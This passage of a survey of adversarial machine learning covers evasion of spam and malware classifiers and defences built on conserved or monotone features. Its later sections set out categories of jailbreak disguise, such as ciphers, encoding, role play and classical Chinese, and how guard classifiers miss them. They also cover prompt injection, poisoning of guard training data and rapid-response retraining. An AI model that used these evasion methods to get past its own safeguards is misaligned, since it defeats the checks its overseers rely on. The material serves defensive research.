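One method compares the actual alterations to a picture with those that each possible target would require. It identified all the targets, even on the defended network. But it needs an unaltered copy of each picture, and a mail provider rarely has a spammer's original advertisement.

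Very different attackers can produce exactly the same attack, so some facts about an attacker can't be recovered from attacks. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what it believes about the classifier, what changes it can make, and what it wants. They prove that, for linear models, a defender can assume anything about two of the three and still find a version of the third that makes the observed attack the attacker's best choice.

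Suppose a spammer adds "meeting" to an advertisement but leaves in "free". The spammer might keep "free" because removing it would lose too many customers, or because they don't know that the filter counts it. The message is the same in both cases, but the reason matters if the provider gives "free" more weight. A spammer who needs the word will find it harder to get past the filter without losing customers, while one who didn't know can delete it after learning that the filter penalizes it.

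SHERLOC, the method that gives the paper its title, looks for an attacker who would have behaved as the real one did. It chooses beliefs K, capabilities C and objectives O to minimise

Σ ‖aᵢ − a*(xᵢ; K, C, O)‖,

where aᵢ is the change that the attacker made to input xᵢ, and a* is the best change for an attacker with those characteristics. On a dataset about energy and another about breast cancer, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks perfectly, but their characteristics were further from the truth than the initial guess had been. With a linear model, the best change is often the same for every input, so seeing more attacks doesn't help.

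Curved models reveal more because the best change differs from one input to the next. On artificial data with simple curved models, Choi and colleagues recovered the attackers' capabilities and objectives almost completely. Their estimates of what attackers believed about the model were less accurate, scoring at most 0.72, where 1 is as good as knowing the truth and 0 is no better than the initial guess.

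Defences built on the inferred attackers still gave about 90 to 100 per cent of the improvement a defender would get from knowing the real attacker. A defender may therefore not need to know why attackers behave as they do, at least for the next defence. However, these tests favoured the defender, who had both the original and the altered inputs and knew the general mathematical form of the attacker. The approach could fail in cases like that of the two spammers who kept the word "free", because they would respond differently to a new filter.

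### When adapting becomes cheaper

Estimates of how hard a change is for attackers also go out of date when technology makes it easier. Language models, for example, have made it easy to reword phishing messages.

In the model from the Kenyan experiment, halving c doubles each person's response to a given rule. It also doubles the differences between people's responses, which quadruples the squared error from those differences. A rule that was robust to last year's costs may need much smaller weights on the behaviours that software can now change.

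The scoring website in the previous section shows how this can affect honest users. When each extra point cost 1 unit and acceptance was worth 2, a threshold of 4.5 kept out spammers with scores of 0, 1.5 and 2.5. If AI halves the cost for spammers, the ones at 1.5 and 2.5 can both reach 4.5 at a profit, so the website has to raise its threshold to 6.5 to keep them out. Honest users at 3, 4 and 5 can all still qualify at a profit if AI halves their costs too. If it doesn't, the users at 3 and 4 give up, because qualifying would cost them 3.5 and 2.5 units, more than acceptance is worth.

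AI lowers some barriers to evading a classifier more than others. A language model can reword an advertisement a thousand times, or send the test messages that Lowd and Meek's attacker needed, with little human effort, but it can't make the advertisement sell anything once the offer has been removed. Estimates based mainly on effort are therefore likely to go out of date sooner than estimates based on how much a change reduces the attack's value.

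## Relying on features the attack cannot do without

If a defender can find features that an attack needs, it matters less how hard each change is for the attacker, because changing those features means giving up the attack. In an advertisement for a cheap mortgage, the necessary feature is the offer. In malware, such features are harder to identify, because a file has thousands of measurable properties and only a few of them are needed to do damage. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduces a way to find them automatically in malicious PDFs. It calls a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function.

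### Finding conserved features by breaking the file

Tong and colleagues began with the classifier that Xu and colleagues had evaded, which uses 6,087 structural paths. (Xu and colleagues called it Hidost. Tong and colleagues call it SL2013 and use "Hidost" for a later version with 961 paths.) Their program deletes one object at a time from a malicious file and opens the modified file in a virtual machine. If the file still behaves maliciously, the path to that object is not conserved. If the malicious behaviour stops, the program puts an object from a harmless PDF in the same place, and counts the path as conserved only if the attack fails again. Because different files give different lists, the program then drops any path that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in.

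Only eight of the 6,087 paths proved necessary to the attack. Some lead to the script that carries it out. Others, such as the path to the document's pages, also occur in harmless files, but the script breaks without them. Features that often accompany attacks in past data aren't always ones the attacks need, so a standard statistical method for choosing the eight most predictive paths picked only three of the necessary ones. It had to keep 510 paths before it included all eight.

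A classifier that used only the eight conserved paths resisted every attack by Xu and colleagues' search program, but it was much worse at ordinary detection. At a setting that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless files, it still missed 11 per cent of malicious ones.

### Keeping simulated attacks realistic

Tong and colleagues got better results by using all the features and retraining in rounds against a simulated attacker. Normally, this attacker can change any feature, including the ones that make the malware work, so the classifier trains partly on "malware" that would do nothing. They therefore had the attacker

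minimise f(x) + λ · c(x, xᵢ), with every conserved feature of x the same as in xᵢ,

where f is the maliciousness score, xᵢ the original file, c the cost of change and λ the weight on that cost. The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test files that the search program failed to disguise.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
| On the search program's own disguises | 96 | 98 |
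| On simulated changes to any feature | 62 | 70 |
| On simulated changes, conserved features fixed | 87 | 100 |
| On simulated changes, only JavaScript features fixed | 100 | 53 |

(Xu and colleagues had reported that every file got past SL2013. Tong and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in how the search program read the features.)

Training on the search program's disguised files worked well against that program but often failed against others. One of these others, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose harmless features to add. Most of the classifiers trained on the search program's files caught none of MalGAN's, while those trained with conserved features fixed caught all of them. MalGAN produced lists of features here, not working PDFs, so this is weaker evidence than the results in the table. Still, the classifiers trained on a rough simulation of many possible changes handled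 a new attack better than those trained on real examples of one attack.

The last row shows that the choice of conserved features matters. Fixing only the JavaScript features, as an expert might, worked best for one classifier but worse than fixing nothing for the other.

### Attacks that hide or replace a necessary feature

An attacker may find another way to do what a supposedly necessary feature does. In the test data, 14 per cent of the malicious PDFs didn't use JavaScript, even though it seems essential to such files. The attacker can also keep the feature and hide it from the classifier. The PDF format lets any letter in a name be written as a code number, so an attacker can disguise a script's label from a simple scanner and a PDF reader will still run the script.

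Tong and colleagues used this trick against a version of PDFRate that records only whether each of its 135 features is present. A classifier built on its four conserved features caught none of the disguised files. The version retrained on all 135 features, with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98 per cent. A version retrained without fixing any features caught every disguised file, so the broad retraining protected the classifier here, not the conserved features.

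Another attack inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, along a path the classifier doesn't check. It got a substantial share of files past the classifiers that used only conserved paths. An attack can need a script without needing any particular path to it. Tong and colleagues suggest that classifiers based on common paths may be inherently hard to protect.

Making a classifier provably resistant to some changes can also make it harder to evade with others. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes classifiers with provable resistance to specified changes in a PDF's structure, and reports that evasion also became harder for attackers who weren't limited to those changes.

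### Monotone classifiers

Many of the disguises in earlier sections work by adding things, such as innocent words, fonts or imports. A monotone classifier is one in which adding a feature can never make an input look safer. If x ≤ x′ means that x′ has every feature that x has, the condition is

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The toy spam filter becomes monotone if it ignores words with negative scores. The advertisement with "free", "winner" and "click" then scores 4.5 whatever the spammer adds. But the colleague's email about the thesis scores 3.0, so the provider has to raise the threshold from 0 to, say, 4 to let it through. An advertisement with only "free" and "winner" scores 3.5 and also gets through.

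Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to Windows malware. They examined 13 categories of features to find which changes a malware author could easily make without breaking the program. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept those that are hard to change in at least one direction. For example, an author can easily add an import, but removing one is hard if the program needs its function.

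Some features needed redefining. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the feature records that the signature is missing. Attackers can switch between packers (tools that hide a program's contents), so a single feature records whether the program uses any packer.

If the monotone classifier detects a program, no combination of the permitted changes will hide it, even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. The guarantee doesn't help with malware that the classifier already misses. On programs collected after the training period, the monotone classifier caught 61.9 per cent of malware with 1.0 per cent false positives, compared with 74.6 per cent and 0.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points in detection the cost of security. It includes the effects of both dropping features and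 imposing the monotone constraint.

Combining the two classifiers, so that a program was flagged if either one flagged it, recovered most of the loss. One such combination caught 73 per cent of malware with 1.1 per cent false positives. The monotone classifier alone caught 56 per cent, and the guarantee covers only those detections, so an attacker could still hide the other 17 per cent by adding features.

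The monotone classifier also went out of date. One version trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57 per cent of the malware that came next, but by June 2014 it caught only 44 per cent and produced more false positives. The constraint prevents attackers from disguising known malware by adding to it, but new malware may lack the features the classifier learned to look for.

Attackers can also remove features, for example by rewriting the code so that it no longer needs a suspicious import. Incer and colleagues expect this to be harder but not impossible. Signatures may also be easier to get than they assumed. Microsoft, which added monotone classifiers to its antivirus service in late 2018, reports that some malware authors impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues trusted only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious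 ones, which would exclude most such certificates. Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore certificates and run alongside its ordinary classifiers. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

The same constraint works on logs of what a program does as it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line of the log can only raise the estimated probability of malware, so later harmless actions can't lower it.

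Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one if its features are processed in the right way. Finding the right processing is difficult.

### A 2026 test on Android malware

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce the cost of monotonicity. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector got more than 96 per cent of detected malware past each ordinary detector in the table, and none past the monotone versions. These are the F1 scores without any attack:

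| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20 |

MalSets, the new detector, uses a neural network to turn each feature s of an app into a list of numbers φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on. It keeps the largest value in each position and computes the score

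Σ wⱼ · max over s of φⱼ(s) + b, with every weight wⱼ at least 0.

If one suspicious feature has a value of 0.9 in some position, adding a hundred harmless features with values of 0.1 in that position leaves the maximum at 0.9. Summing the values would also be monotone, but harmless apps with many features could then get high scores.

MalSets can also use features that appeared only after training, because a general language model converts each feature's name into numbers. The other detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, for 32 per cent of the malware, some harmless app had all the same features and more. A monotone detector can't flag such malware without also flagging the harmless app. With an unlimited list, the share of such malware was 3 per cent.

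Retraining on disguised malware brought the ordinary version of MalSets close to the monotone version. In each monthly update, an analyst labelled the 400 apps that the detector was least sure about. When these could include disguised malware, the ordinary version's F1 under attack was 36.7, compared with 38.4 for the monotone version. But if the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, the app was unlikely to reach the analyst. The ordinary version's F1 then fell to 30.3, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove malicious features, and describe defending against them as an open problem.

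### Gaming and real improvement

Sometimes changing an input to get a better decision also makes that decision correct, as when a child reads books that were bought to impress a school. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that most work on strategic classification rules this out by assuming that changing the features doesn't change the correct label.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a company that judges programmers by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If skill merely leads people to contribute, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising their skill, which is gaming. Past data may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues define the improvement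 that a classifier f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the quality that the company cares about, here skill. They say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise.

They prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also discover causes. Suppose a method either produces such a rule or correctly reports that none exists. The company can apply it to a setting where contributions take no effort to change and everything else takes too much. If the method finds a rule, contributions cause skill, and if it reports that none exists, they don't. Repeating this test for each linked pair of variables reveals the direction of every causal link, which past data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that wherever one thing causes another, some change to the first would improve the second. Björkegren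 and colleagues' experiment in Nairobi measured how hard it was for people to change their phone use, but a lender would also need to know whether those changes made anyone a better borrower.

A classifier can sometimes use features that are only signs of skill. For example, a company that hires programmers based on test scores can encourage them to improve if studying is the easiest way to raise the score, even though the score itself doesn't make anyone a better programmer.

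For a spammer, "improvement" would mean sending something that is no longer spam. Adding the word "meeting" to a mortgage advertisement is gaming, because the message is still an advertisement. If the spammer deletes the offer instead, the provider has no reason to block the message. If a filter relied on the features that make a message spam, a spammer could not get spam past it with superficial changes.

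A mail provider only needs to make gaming its filter unprofitable, not to make spammers behave better. A feature that doesn't cause anything can serve that purpose if it is expensive to fake. Some features are also necessary to an attack without being a cause of harm, such as the list of pages that a malicious PDF may need. Knowing one cause of harm doesn't rule out others either, since an attacker who can't use a script may have another method.

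Defenders against malware have one advantage over the company, because they can do causal experiments on the input itself. Tong and colleagues, for example, deleted part of a file and ran it again. Nobody can remove an applicant's open-source contributions to see whether the skill disappears.

### Cutting off the spammer's payments

Spam that sells something also depends on customers being able to pay. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the websites and servers behind it, and made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went. The data covered almost a billion web addresses on close to 18 million domains, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). Yet a handful of banks processed the payments for 95 per cent of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised. One bank in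 Azerbaijan handled over 60 per cent of the researchers' purchases.

Domains are cheap to replace, but a bank willing to take these payments is much harder to find. In the attacker's formula, losing the bank lowers U, the value of getting through, instead of raising W, the cost of a particular disguise. Suppose the value of a delivered mortgage advertisement falls from 10 units to 3. Misspelling "mortgage", which costs 4, is no longer worthwhile, but hiding a word for 1 unit still is. If the value falls below 1, neither disguise is worthwhile, and the provider hasn't had to change its filter.

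Companies whose products were being copied soon began to use this weakness by making test purchases to identify the seller's bank and then complaining to Visa or MasterCard. A bank that accepts such a complaint has to prevent further sales or face escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). The seller's account typically closed within a month, according to the same reporting, excerpted in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*.

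The effect on pirated software was large. Savage (2013), a co-author of the 2011 study, reports that Microsoft began complaining in November 2011. That month, one sales programme told its advertisers that its accounts had suddenly been frozen. According to Savage's slides, 90 per cent of pirated-software programmes folded, and new ones shut down quickly. The remaining advertisers refused to sell Microsoft software.

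That refusal was one way of adapting, since it removed the product that attracted complaints. McCoy (2016), another co-author, describes how payment processors also built systems to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers' orders through, and shared blacklists with each other. The processors were in effect running a classifier that investigators had to evade. These reports count closed sales programmes but don't measure how much spam people received afterwards. Disrupting card payments would also do little against attackers who earn money in other ways, such as by stealing passwords.

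### Persuasion techniques as signs of a scam

Scammers also need to persuade their victims, so a classifier could look for persuasion instead of particular words. *PsyScam* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes scams in terms of nine persuasion techniques, including impersonating an authority, threatening a loss, promising unlikely riches and creating urgency. A language model labeled the techniques in each of 1,126 scam reports, and people checked the labels.

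The best classifier, a language model trained on these labels, identified the techniques with an F1 of 86.7. A support vector machine that used only weighted word counts scored 85.7. Vocabulary alone therefore predicts the technique labels almost as well as the language model does. If a classifier recognises urgency by the word "urgent", attackers can evade it by using different words, as they could with old spam filters.

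Nobody in this line of work has yet shown that the techniques carry over to new scams. Ma and colleagues removed near-duplicate reports but mixed the kinds of scam together before splitting the data into training and test sets. A test of transfer would leave one kind, such as job scams, out of training and then test on it. Every report in the collection also describes a scam, so the results don't show how often the classifier would flag honest messages. These can use the same techniques, as when a shop says an offer ends tonight or a bank warns customers about real problems with their accounts.

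A scam probably needs some form of persuasion, but not any particular one of the nine techniques. In another of the paper's tests, language models rewrote scam messages to add a technique the original lacked. GPT-4.1 succeeded 88 per cent of the time, according to an automatic labeller. Adding a technique is therefore easy, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether scammers could remove one and still get people to pay.

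## Learning to recognise a new attack from a few examples

Sooner or later, an attack will get past every feature a classifier relies on. The defender may at first catch only one or two examples of it, far fewer than the 500,000 messages used to train the Hotmail filters that Lowd and Meek attacked. Scheduled retraining would eventually include more examples, but the attack keeps working until then.

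A few examples can be enough if the defender can work out what else the same attacker would send. Suppose a mail provider catches one advertisement that spells "m0rtgage" with a zero. The message also has 40 accidental details that are rare in legitimate mail, such as a mention of Leeds and the signature "Brenda". A learning algorithm can't distinguish the disguise from these details using one message, so it could produce a filter that looks for "Brenda" and misses the attacker's next message.

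To find out which details matter, the provider can have a program write new advertisements that use the same disguise to sell other things in other words. If each accidental detail has probability q of surviving in any one variant, the expected number that all n variants still share is

m · qⁿ,

where m is the number of accidental details in the original. With 40 details and a q of 1/2, ten variants leave an average of 0.04. The digit in the middle of a word is then almost certainly the only thing they all have in common.

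This works only if the program changes what the spammer would change. If every variant replaces an "o" with a zero, the filter may learn to look for zeros and miss "mortg@ge". If the spammer puts the text in a picture instead, the variants don't help at all, because a text filter doesn't process pictures.

Adversarial training also uses invented attacks, but there the developer has to define the perturbation set Δ in advance. Nobody can write down every way to reword an advertisement, so a program that rewrites observed attacks takes the place of Δ. Training then looks for the classifier f that achieves

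min over f of E[ℓ(attack, f(x′))] + E[ℓ(harmless, f(z))],

where x′ is a variant that the program wrote and z is a harmless input. The classifier's loss on attacks is now an average over the variants instead of the loss from the most damaging change. It can therefore be low even if a few variants still get through, and an attacker who finds one of those can use it repeatedly.

### Jailbreaks and guard classifiers

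Most of the research on this method concerns jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse, such as for help with making weapons. To block jailbreaks, many companies add a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks what users send, what the chatbot answers, or both. Developers can retrain the guard without changing the chatbot.

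Guards have the same weakness as spam filters. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 harmful requests in three ways, by encoding the text, embedding it in computer code, and wrapping it in a template of instructions. Llama Guard, a widely used guard from Meta, caught 72 per cent of the original requests, but only 50 per cent of those in the template, 20 per cent of those in code and 12 per cent of the encoded ones. The rewriting left the harmful purpose unchanged, so the guard had relied heavily on surface features.

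### One example and a thousand variants

Some of the strongest defences against jailbreaks had failed within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how well a defender could block a jailbreak after seeing it work a few times. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, has six attack strategies, including hiding a request inside another task, leading up to it over several messages and writing it in cipher.

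Peng and colleagues ran each strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. They showed the defender a few successful attacks from one set, used another to test the same strategies on new requests, and used the last to test altered versions of the strategies, such as a different cipher. The targets were three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind a version of Llama Guard that checked the user's input. A larger language model judged whether an attack had produced a harmful answer.

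Another language model produced variants by reading one observed jailbreak, summarising its strategy and writing a new prompt that applied the strategy to a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy, many of which did not work as intended. For example, one prompt that was meant to request something dangerous instead contained a question about how to build a household warning signal.

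Peng and colleagues compared five defences that used the observed attacks and their variants:

- Guard fine-tuning retrains the guard on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Regex has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocks any prompt that fits one of the patterns.
- Embedding turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then fits a linear classifier to the lists.
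- Guard few-shot leaves the guard's weights alone and shows it the five known attacks most similar to the incoming prompt.
- Defense prompt adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the end of the user's message.

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent on the same strategies and 93.6 per cent on the altered versions. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2 per cent of the time, and an altered version about 3.2 per cent. A guard can block more attacks just by becoming stricter, so Peng and colleagues reset the guard's threshold after training to keep the overall refusal rate on the training data the same.

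Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the variety that the variants added. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on the single observed example of each strategy, repeated to keep the training set the same size, attacks succeeded an average of 12 per cent of the time across both tests. With up to 1,000 variants per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3 per cent. The choice of language model to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest reduced attack success by about 40 per cent, though the improvement wasn't steady in between.

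### Why text patterns carried over less well

The regex defence learned almost as quickly. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 15. But when the attacker altered the strategy, the regex and embedding defences both lost more of their advantage than the fine-tuned guard did. They also gained less from more variants, which roughly halved the success rate of attacks against them but cut it by about nine-tenths for the fine-tuned guard.

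A likely reason is that a text pattern records what an attack looks like. Patterns written for a thousand prompts in one cipher will match many more prompts in that cipher but perhaps none in another. The embedding defence can recognise rewording, but it uses a ready-made measure of meaning that training doesn't adjust. Fine-tuning changes how the guard processes a prompt, so the guard can learn features unavailable to the other two methods. Peng and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

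The best method depends on how many variants the defender can make. The defence prompt beat both fine-tuning and regex when there were no variants, but it barely improved as the number grew.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests. Fine-tuning had the smallest effect, but this may be partly because Peng and colleagues took the harmless prompts for both training and testing from WildChat, a collection of messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. The guard may have learned to recognise ordinary WildChat messages, which would not stop the system from refusing other kinds of harmless prompts.

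### What the benchmark assumes

The altered attacks were unseen variants of the six strategies that the defender already knew. The 93.6 per cent reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would work on the first day of an attack that resembles none of them.

Peng and colleagues also prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody adjusted them after the retrained guard blocked them. An attacker who knows how the guard learns might target whatever the variants leave out, which Peng and colleagues say needs more research. Nasr and colleagues later found that adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences they tested, which is a reason to expect the attacks' true success rate to be higher.

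The method also needs someone to notice the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the company can identify harmful answers after it has sent them, using checks that are too slow or expensive to run beforehand. If the checks miss a jailbreak, the guard gets no example to learn from.

Even when they work, the attack succeeds until the update arrives. Suppose attackers make a attempts a day, of which a share p₀ succeed before the update and p₁ after it. If the update takes T days, the number of successes over D days is

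a · [p₀ · T + p₁ · (D − T)].

In an example where attackers make 100 attempts a day, 50 per cent succeed before the update and 3.2 per cent after it. They would succeed about 143 times in a 30-day month if the update came after one day, and 564 times if it came after ten. That difference matters a lot if each success does a little harm, as with spam. If one success is enough to cause a disaster, the 50 on the first day are too many. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own in such cases, and think it is suited to stopping attackers who need to keep using a jailbreak for a long time.

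### Faster updates at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the method on about 16,000 prompts written by people it had invited to attack an earlier system (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). It split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a guard on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent.

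This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because the later prompts include any new ideas people had developed by then. But people wrote those prompts against the old system. The same people could also have contributed to both halves, which would make the later attacks resemble the earlier ones.

The figures from the two tests can't be compared directly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, while others require the answer to serve the harmful purpose.

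Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create the new guard and one to two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into service could take days. The new guard also blocked more harmless questions, with false positives rising from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic expects adding harmless biology questions to the training data to lower that rate.

In arguing for relying on quick updates, Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a weapon with a chatbot's help would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that stopped working after a few days would then be of limited use. The company says its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough.

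Some jailbreaks may also have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks used to attack computer systems assigns higher ratings to those that work on many kinds of task, and allows a further increase when a fix would take a long time. Anthropic published the scale in July 2026, after a 19-day suspension of its Fable 5 model over a jailbreak. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a new classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the method researchers had reported. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles altered versions of the method.

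### What carried over at Sangfor

The most detailed account of such a system in regular use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updated a small guard to detect six threats between April and June 2026. Three were requests disguised by rewriting them in classical Chinese, as role play or in mathematical symbols. The other three, gambling and two kinds of misinformation, were harmful topics that the guard had not covered.

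For each threat, staff collect at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new topic, the harmless prompts are about that topic too. For example, a request for help with gambling is paired with a request for ways to discourage it. Without the harmless prompts, the guard could learn to block everything that mentions gambling, much as Anthropic's guard came to block more prompts about biology.

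The system next runs the current guard on the new prompts. It keeps all the hard prompts, which the guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and a sample of the easy ones, which it classifies correctly and with high confidence. Keeping only the hard prompts would make the training set unbalanced. For example, the original guard missed more than half of the harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard gambling prompts were harmful. Training on the hard prompts alone gave an F1 of 90.1 on gambling, compared with 98.6 when the training set included the easy sample.

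Finally, the system trains a new guard on the selected prompts from this threat and all earlier threats. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. When staff did the updates by hand, each took 40 to 90 hours.

The updates came one after another, so Ming and colleagues' results also show how much training a guard on some threats helps it detect others. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on prompts taken mostly from real traffic.

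| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the guard's score on a given threat by 3 to 11 points, while the update for that threat raised it by 11 to 74. After five updates, the guard was still poor at recognising requests disguised in mathematical symbols, and it became good at this only after training on examples of that disguise.

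The training carried over much better to attacks that used the same kind of disguise. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on attacks they had reproduced from published research and kept out of training. The relevant update raised the score from 74.8 to 94.0 on an attack that used classical Chinese, and from 77.3 to 92.4 on one that used mathematical or logical notation.

An F1 score can obscure the kind of error a guard makes. The original guard had a respectable F1 score of 84.1 on role play but flagged 67 per cent of the harmless role-play prompts. After the update, it flagged 1.7 per cent of them and still caught 97.7 per cent of the harmful ones.

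Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 threats that arose in the period. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little written material online, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues say it failed because the language models that write the training prompts are weak in such languages. The defender had examples of this attack but couldn't generate good variants of it.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that jailbreaks in real use have changed gradually, which helps explain why frequent updates can keep up with them. It also reports that its update method would perform poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appeared.

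### Catching the first examples

Both Anthropic and Sangfor need a supply of early examples. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a report of a jailbreak that works across a whole subject, and also searches public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. These methods can reveal an attack before many people use it, if whoever finds it prefers the reward to keeping it secret.

A company can also search for attacks itself. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated attackers had found a new class of prompt injection against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The company retrained the agent on such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop, but says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

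Yang and colleagues tried to find new jailbreaks in the traffic by looking for prompts unlike those in the training data. Their guard turns a prompt x into a list of numbers h(x) and measures

d(x) = min over c of √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)],

where c is "safe" or "unsafe" and μ_c is the average list for training prompts of that class. Σ records how much the numbers normally vary, so that a difference of a given size counts for less where large differences are common. If d(x) is above a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and trains on it.

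In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method found 95.5 per cent of the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The guard then needed a median of two training steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest case took 38 steps.

The detector did much worse on Sangfor's threats. Ming and colleagues found that it flagged none of the prompts for the two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary messages. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20 to 60 per cent of the prompts. This kind of detector relies on unusual form, which is a surface feature, so an attacker can avoid it by writing normally.

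Sangfor similarly measures how far a conversation is in meaning, on average, from the ten closest ones in the training data. It groups the most distant conversations and alerts staff once a group has at least 30 members. This spares staff from reviewing isolated oddities, but up to 29 similar conversations can pass before anyone looks.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders who submit examples of attacks can corrupt the guard's training data, causing it to block harmless messages or miss later attacks. Partly to make this harder, Sangfor has staff confirm each new threat before the system starts training.

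### Recognising a new malware family

Generating variants is harder for malware than for text, because a careless change can stop the program from running. Researchers have more often used known families to learn a measure of similarity between programs. A classifier can then look for other members of a new family by comparing programs with a few examples of it.

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, train a neural network to place each Windows program at a point in a space where related programs lie close together. Each training step uses a program a, another program p from the same family and a program n from a different one. The network learns to reduce

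max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α),

where D is the squared distance between two points and α is a safety margin. Suppose D(a, p) is 2, D(a, n) is 2.5 and α is 1. The loss is 0.5, so training moves a closer to its relative or further from the stranger. Once the stranger is at least 1 unit further away than the relative, the loss is zero and this trio needs no more training. A second part of the loss keeps enough information in each point to reconstruct the program's original features, since details that don't separate the known families may matter for a new one.

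The system then groups the known programs into clusters and records the distance from each cluster's centre to its outermost member. If a new program is further than this from the centre of its nearest cluster, the system sets it aside as possibly from a new family. When enough of these programs form their own cluster, its centre can represent a new family.

The system's task was to identify which family a piece of malware belonged to. It recognised unseen families from only a few labelled samples, with an average F1 of 0.85. Retraining the network after collecting more samples raised this to 0.94. A defender also needs to distinguish the new family from harmless software, which may be harder if the harmless programs vary more than the malware does.

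*A Hybrid Approach to Malware Detection* (2026) tests that distinction with meta-learning, which trains a model on many small detection tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Given one example, the model correctly classified 806 of 1,000 malicious programs and 945 of 1,000 harmless ones. Its results improved as the number of examples rose to 50.

The test used equal numbers of malicious and harmless programs, so the one-example result looks more useful than it would be in practice. If 1 per cent of 10,000 programs were malicious, the model would catch about 81 of the 100 and raise about 545 false alarms. Only around one alarm in eight would be correct. A security team might use such a model to choose which files to examine, but it would be too inaccurate to delete files on its own.

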